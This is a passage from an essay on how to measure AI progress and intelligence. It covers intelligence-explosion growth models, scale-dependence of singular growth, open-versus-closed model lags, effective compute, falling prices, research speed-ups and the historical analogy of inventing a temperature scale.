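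Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He asks anyone who does to explain what they mean by intelligence, and why this kind of intelligence would make machines proportionately better at designing machines. This is a fair demand, but he also relies on the linear gains in chess that Thompson and colleagues found. Those gains depend on the Elo scale, so they don't show that intelligence grows slowly.

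### Counting AI labour instead of intelligence

Recent economic models mostly avoid these problems by measuring how much research AI systems can do. Ord describes a model in which AI already does research as well as people, and A stands for the AI's computational efficiency. If the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, A has doubled. Unlike intelligence, A has a clear unit and a true zero.

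The models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β is positive because ideas get harder to find, so with a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth in A slows.

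If AI does all the research, labour, L, is computing power, C, multiplied by A. Replacing L with CA makes the absolute growth rate of A proportional to A to the power 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, this exponent is 1.3, so each doubling of A raises its percentage growth rate by about 23%, and A becomes infinite in a finite time. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling lowers the percentage growth rate by about 7%, and no explosion occurs.

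Ord points out that this is really an explosion of efficiency, or of labour. He considers it a lower bound on what could happen, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. It is also unclear what that labour could accomplish, since more computing might not help much with problems where nobody has a clear way to score the answers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also criticises the usual model for assuming that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

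Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

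Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks. If research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, even unlimited AI labour can make it at most ten times as productive, the same limit as for Thorstad's program. Under Tadepalli's main estimate, more of one task can partly make up for less of another, which raises the limit to about 370 times.

The model still contains a general level of technology, which Tadepalli says "has no natural units". Squaring it would change several numbers in his equations, but not the two ratios that determine whether an explosion occurs. One ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff. Efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07. If the ratio is above 1, efficiency more than doubles each time the cumulative amount of research doubles.

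The other ratio does the same for capability, and Tadepalli estimates it at 3.45. He combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of research tasks, and calculates that every doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs humans. The estimate rests on the assumption that METR's tasks are typical of AI research, although real work is often messier.

Both ratios are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9% a year to more than tripling every year. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. He warns that this 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

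Within a single task, the model still treats better work as more work. It would count an AI that chose research directions better than any human as a cheap supply of ordinary researchers for that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which other forecasters consider important and which is closer to what Good described.

### Growth that is infinite on many scales

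Ord asks what one can say about growth in intelligence itself when nobody knows the right scale. Suppose A is some measure of intelligence and its rate of growth depends on its current level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

Whether growth is "super-exponential" depends on the scale. If A grows at a rate proportional to A, it grows exponentially and its logarithm grows linearly. If A instead grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on, it eventually overtakes every exponential. But its logarithm grows only roughly as the square of time, which is slower than exponential.

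In singular growth, A passes every finite level before some fixed date. Each small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by the growth rate f(A), so growth is singular if these times, added up from the starting level to infinity, have a finite total.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A squared. Then A equals 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as time t approaches 1. The table compares A with its natural logarithm and with A/(1 + A), both of which preserve the order of A's values.

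| Time | A | Logarithm of A | A/(1 + A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Approaching 1 | grows without limit | grows without limit | approaches 1 |

Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. A and its logarithm are similar, so people who use either one will agree that growth is singular and on the date of the singularity, even if they disagree on a unit or a zero point. Similarity resembles Chalmers's loose link between G and H, except that it has to hold in both directions.

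The measure A/(1 + A) equals 1/(2 − t), so it only reaches 1 at time 1, when A becomes infinite. Its rate of growth, like A's, equals its own square. Someone who tracked only this measure and trusted the equation would predict that it would become infinite at time 2 and expect nothing unusual at time 1. If the measure were a share of tasks completed, it couldn't go above 1, and the equation would have to fail. If the measure could go higher, progress might continue smoothly past the date on which A became infinite.

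Something similar happened in physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which a quantity became infinite at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, meaning that it came from the way Schwarzschild had labelled positions and disappeared in better coordinates. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates.

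Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. Suppose a system fails on 4% of its tasks, and that rate falls by one percentage point a year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Tasks per failure | 25 | 33 | 50 | 100 | infinite |

The number of tasks per failure explodes, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. Similarly, an AI system with an infinite time horizon could complete METR's kind of task at any length and still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity. Another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A singularity in the time horizon therefore doesn't imply one in intelligence.

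### Cycle times and finite growth

In the equation, improvement is continuous, but designing and training a new AI system takes time. Ord calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time. If every generation takes at least a month, only a finite number fit into any finite period, so intelligence stays finite even if every machine is a million times as intelligent as the last.

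If generation times shrink fast enough, a score that gains only one point per generation will pass every finite level within a finite time. For example, if generations take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. But if they take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, their total length has no limit, so the score is still finite at every date. The two cases differ only in the generation times, which can be measured in years. The measure of intelligence only has to keep rising past every level.

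Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero, and few people expect infinite intelligence. Training data, hardware or the laws of physics could stop the growth much earlier. He thinks an explosion might begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens the generations, settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off.

Observing part of such a process can't show whether it would have become singular. Suppose the rate of growth is A squared until A reaches 1,000, and proportional to A after that. Every measurement up to 1,000 would match the singular curve in the table, but A would then grow exponentially and never become infinite. Ord therefore treats measured returns as limited evidence and recommends also tracking how quickly and how far generation times can fall.

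The choice of scale matters again if growth stays finite. If the growth in the table stopped at time 0.99, 91% of the total gain in A would have come after time 0.9. The share would be half on the logarithmic scale and about a sixth on the scale of A/(1 + A). None of the three measures would have become infinite, so Ord's result couldn't determine whether the growth after time 0.9 was an explosion.

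## Can growth be described without a unit of intelligence?

Some claims about speed require only a ranking of systems and the dates when they reached each level. Suppose a test ranks AI systems correctly, but nobody knows how much intelligence each point represents. One developer's best score rises from 10 to 20 in twelve months, and a rival's does the same in six. The rival improved twice as fast on average, because both made the same gain, whatever its size.

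The table shows speeds in points per month, first with the raw scores and then with an order-preserving transformation of them. It also includes the first developer's next stretch, from 20 to 30.

| | Raw score | 100 minus 1000/score |
|---|---|---|
| First developer, 10 to 20 in 12 months | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Rival, 10 to 20 in 6 months | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| First developer, 20 to 30 in 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |

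The rival is twice as fast as the first developer in both columns. But between the two stretches, the first developer's speed doubles in one column and falls by a third in the other. To compare speeds on different stretches, we need to know how long each stretch is, which requires equal units or at least a limit on how unequal they are. Any claim that the best AI is accelerating requires this comparison, because the best AI covers each stretch only once.

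### Months behind

Some companies release AI models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that determine how the model behaves. People usually measure the lag between these models and the best closed ones in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each open model's score on one index and found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. We can understand Kimi's three-month lag without knowing what the 31 points between its score of 337 and the 368 of the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, represent.

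The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

Other estimates differ. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the ECI since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months on METR's data. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. These estimates can differ even though all are in months, because tests of different abilities rank models differently and developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not.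 An estimated lag therefore still depends on whether the test measures the right thing.

Changes in the lag between open-weight and closed developers show which group is advancing faster. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Open-weight developers took 653 days to advance from that level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's, and closed developers took 719 days to make the same advance, so open-weight developers were about 10% faster on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. If we start instead from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind in July 2024, the two groups advanced at almost the same speed. Neither comparison shows whether AI as a whole sped up.

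### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts (2020), a project that studies the history and likely future of AI, measured how long AI took to progress between levels defined relative to human skill. AI took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play at English draughts, and about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates beginner-level Go programs to 1987 or earlier and superhuman ones to 2017, so progress in Go also took at least 30 years. Image classification took only three years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

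AI took three years to go from beginner level to beating trained people at identifying pictures, but that figure depends on whom we count as a beginner. Five untrained people, allowed five guesses per picture, had a median score of 81%. The program AlexNet passed that score in 2012 with 84.7%, and in 2015 another program beat the better of two trained people. But the best untrained person scored 89%. If we used that score as the beginner level, AI would have reached it after AlexNet, and the time between the two levels would have been shorter.

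AI crossed the human range about ten times as fast in image classification as in Go, but it didn't necessarily improve ten times as fast. The trained human classifiers had practised on a few hundred pictures, while Go champions study for years, so the human range in Go may be far wider. Crossing times are still useful for planning. In Go, the crossing time is how long people had between the first program that played like a beginner and the first that no human could beat.

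### Effective compute

Other measures replace intelligence with something that already has a unit. One is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains the usual calculation with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a year later trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and new algorithms. It estimates that the old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. The new algorithms are therefore about 3.3 times as efficient, and effective compute has grown tenfold.

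The largest training runs use about five times as much computing power each year, and algorithms become roughly two to six times as efficient, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Together, these imply that effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year.

The efficiency figure is much less certain than the computing power. When Ho and colleagues looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less computing, they found that the computing needed fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, and they considered the method quite unreliable. Efficiency also depends on the size of the training run, because some algorithms help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an estimated 22,000-fold gain over ten years with perhaps 20-fold for small runs. In Davidson's example, the new algorithms might be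 only 2.5 times as efficient if the company used them with the old, smaller amount of computing.

Ten times as much effective compute wouldn't mean ten times the intelligence, even if we could measure effective compute perfectly. Lewis imagines a model that matches Claude Mythos with a tenth of the compute. The model would presumably be better if it had as much compute as Mythos, but the calculation doesn't show how much better. In chess, ten times the computing power came with only four times the odds of winning.

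### The price of a fixed level

We can also measure how quickly the cost of a level AI has already reached falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a new OpenAI model could score 75% on the GPQA Diamond science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

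This calculation needs only the order of scores, because it compares prices at a single level. The rate varies between levels, however. Prices fell 75-fold a year just after AI first reached a level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. After a 13-fold fall, a customer can ask thirteen questions for the price of one, but the answers are no better than before, because the calculation by definition holds the level of intelligence fixed.

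A price index that covers models at many levels of capability needs more than a ranking of those models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared two such indices from January 2025 to July 2026. One followed each model's own list price per token, a small piece of text, and fell about 7% a year. The other adjusted for the rising capability of the models on sale and fell about 40% a year, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%.

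That adjustment uses the distances between models on a capability scale, which Zhu estimated from benchmark scores. Zhu then removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But the main estimate of the yearly fall in the logarithm of the price, originally 0.51, shrank by 0.17, with uncertainty wide enough to include no change. Under two other ways of handling measurement error, the corresponding estimates shrank by 0.40 and 0.51. Two scales can therefore rank models almost identically and still give very different growth rates.

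Prices per token can also mislead if newer models use more tokens to finish a job. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task, adjusted for capability, had fallen. Zhu's data covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had found to offer the best value, so they can't be used to test Epoch AI's result.

### Faster research

AI companies sometimes report how much AI speeds up their own researchers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that its staff had become about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that this could mean several things. In the strongest sense, it means that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having staff who work four times as fast without it. Having four times as many staff would be worth less, because people working in parallel can't replace people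 working faster. The article's guess is a speed-up of about 1.55 times in the strongest sense.

The article also estimates what a fourfold speed-up would do for AI progress. Researchers need computers for their experiments, so if only the researchers get faster, research speeds up by less:

$$\text{research speed} = (\text{speed of staff})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing for experiments})^{0.45}$$

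With the same computers, staff who work four times as fast make research about 2.15 times as fast. The article assumes that research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. If staff worked 1.55 times as fast, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. The exponents used to calculate these speed-ups are rough guesses, and the article accepts that quite different ones are plausible.

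If progress is 1.75 times as fast with AI, the company makes in 12 months the progress that would have taken 21 months without it. This compares how long the same progress takes in each case, so it doesn't require a unit of intelligence. However, nobody can observe how long the work would have taken without AI.

In this model, staff who worked ten times as fast would speed up overall progress about 2.7 times. The AI that helped them wouldn't necessarily be ten times as intelligent, because an assistant that quickly handles routine programming might save as much time as one with brilliant ideas.

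Records of finished work are easier to check than staff surveys. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed pieces of code that took very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This is some evidence of faster work, but such days are too rare to show that overall productivity also rose fourfold.

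### Money and working hours

Revenue has a clear unit and a true zero, but one company can earn many times as much as another without having a model that is many times as intelligent. In October 2026, Stewart reported in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) was $65 billion. Moonshot's revenue was about $1 billion. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine weeks earlier.

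Counting hours of work has a similar problem. Stewart describes an estimate by Jason Li, a researcher at Epoch AI, that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of leading models at once. Those copies would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The same chips could run almost 2 billion copies of cheaper models. Replacing the leading models with weaker ones would therefore increase the hours of work at least tenfold.

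Lewis nevertheless considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress, because they are closest to what people care about. The price a customer will pay for an upgrade shows what the upgrade is worth, though not how much more capable the new model is. Few people know whether to worry about an ECI of 300, but everyone would worry if unemployment doubled. Most stories in which AI transforms the world also involve drastic changes to the economy.

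Lewis objects that these indicators are inconsistent, since AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially while any effect on employment is hard to see. Lewis adds that subsidised prices can inflate demand and that AI companies may finance their own customers. Another objection is the Jevons effect, in which people respond to a lower price by using much more of something. If the price of an AI service fell to a thirteenth and people used it 26 times as much, revenue would double even if the service were no better.

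Economic effects also arrive late, which makes them a poor early warning. Lewis replies that people can extrapolate economic trends as they do other trends, though this is risky. A commenter on Lewis's essay illustrated the risk by pointing out that Anthropic's revenue, on its current trend, would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

Lewis would replace broad questions with specific ones where possible. For example, someone who asks whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk could look at the number of incidents, insurance premiums, newly reported software flaws and tests of AI's hacking skills. People may disagree about how much each matters, but they can make predictions about each and check them later. The lag between closed and downloadable models in cybersecurity is similarly useful. If it stays at six or seven months, defenders have about that long after the release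 of a closed model with a dangerous skill before anyone can download a model that has it.

Combining the specific answers into one number brings back some of the original difficulty. Another commenter runs Q16, a company that plans to ask a panel detailed questions every quarter and publish the panel's collective probability that AI is close to a defined threshold. Probabilities have a clear scale, but the commenter concedes that the threshold's definition may not capture what people care about.

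### How temperature got its unit

Lewis also considers a more hopeful possibility, that measuring AI today is like measuring temperature in the early days of thermometers. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People began by roughly ordering things by how hot or cold they felt. Thermoscope readings mostly matched these sensations and then helped to correct them. For example, the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one, but the liquid in a thermoscope stands at the same height.

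The next step was to find fixed points, temperatures that anyone could reproduce. Boiling water was an obvious candidate, but the Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc found that water could get much hotter than its normal boiling point without boiling. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended using the steam above the water, which had a steadier temperature.

Fixed points didn't show how to divide the space between them. Marking a hundred equal steps on a glass tube assumes that the liquid expands evenly. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam, but when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, we would already need to know the true temperature. De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and found that mercury came closest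 to the temperatures he calculated. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which nobody could check independently.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tried to avoid such assumptions. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when they contained air at different densities. These results ruled out mercury as a precise standard but didn't prove that air expands evenly.

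A theory of engines finally supplied the unit. An ideal heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work, and gives off the rest to something cold. The share it turns into work depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance the engine uses. In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and James Joule used this to define temperature:

$$\frac{T_{\text{hot}}}{T_{\text{cold}}} = \frac{\text{heat taken in}}{\text{heat given off}}$$

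If the engine takes in 100 joules and gives off 75, the hot temperature is four-thirds of the cold one, for example 400 and 300 kelvins. Temperature now had a true zero, the point at which the engine would give off no heat. Joule and Thomson also measured how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour, which allowed physicists to make small corrections to their air thermometers.

The theory still left physicists to choose a temperature scale. In 1848 Thomson had proposed a different one, on which every degree yields the same amount of work from a given amount of heat. In modern terms, it was essentially the logarithm of today's scale, so it had no absolute zero. A commenter on Lewis's essay similarly remarks that the step from 10 to 100 kelvins could count as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000. Physicists chose today's scale, which closely matches gas thermometers and makes many physical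 laws simpler.

### What a unit of intelligence would need

Fixed points may be the easiest part for AI. Researchers can store a model and give it a new test years later, but they can't retest the schoolchildren of 1950 as they were then. They could also apply Regnault's test by building the same kind of index from different sets of benchmarks and checking whether the versions agree on the distances between models. Zhu's comparison came close to this, and its two versions agreed on the order of the models but not on the distances between them, much like mercury thermometers made from different glass.

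The harder requirement is a law that relates intelligence to quantities that already have units, as the theory of heat engines related temperature to heat and work. The law would have to hold for every kind of AI system and predict something that can be measured independently, such as how much computation or experience a system needs to solve a new kind of problem.

Lewis sees some reasons for hope. A language model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as its developers use more computing power and data, and effective compute might play a role like that of the ideal engine. AI systems are also easier to study than people, because they don't get tired, and researchers can reset them or remove parts of them with fewer moral worries. Researchers might even break jobs into elementary actions and build a theory of difficulty from those.

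But people agreed about hot and cold long before they had thermometers, whereas they disagree sharply about how capable AI is. Most liquids expand fairly evenly, so early thermometers differed only moderately, while one measure of AI rises in a straight line and another exponentially. AI also has few external reference points like the freezing and boiling of water, and researchers keep designing new tests to suit the latest models. Even with these advantages, it took about 250 years to get from the first thermoscopes to Thomson and Joule's definition of temperature.

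Temperature is also a single quantity, which intelligence may not be. If two objects are each at the same temperature as a third, no heat flows between them when they touch, whatever they are made of. But two minds that match a third on one test can differ widely on another, as people and AI models have done on abstract puzzles and science questions. A successful theory of intelligence might therefore produce several quantities, each with its own unit.
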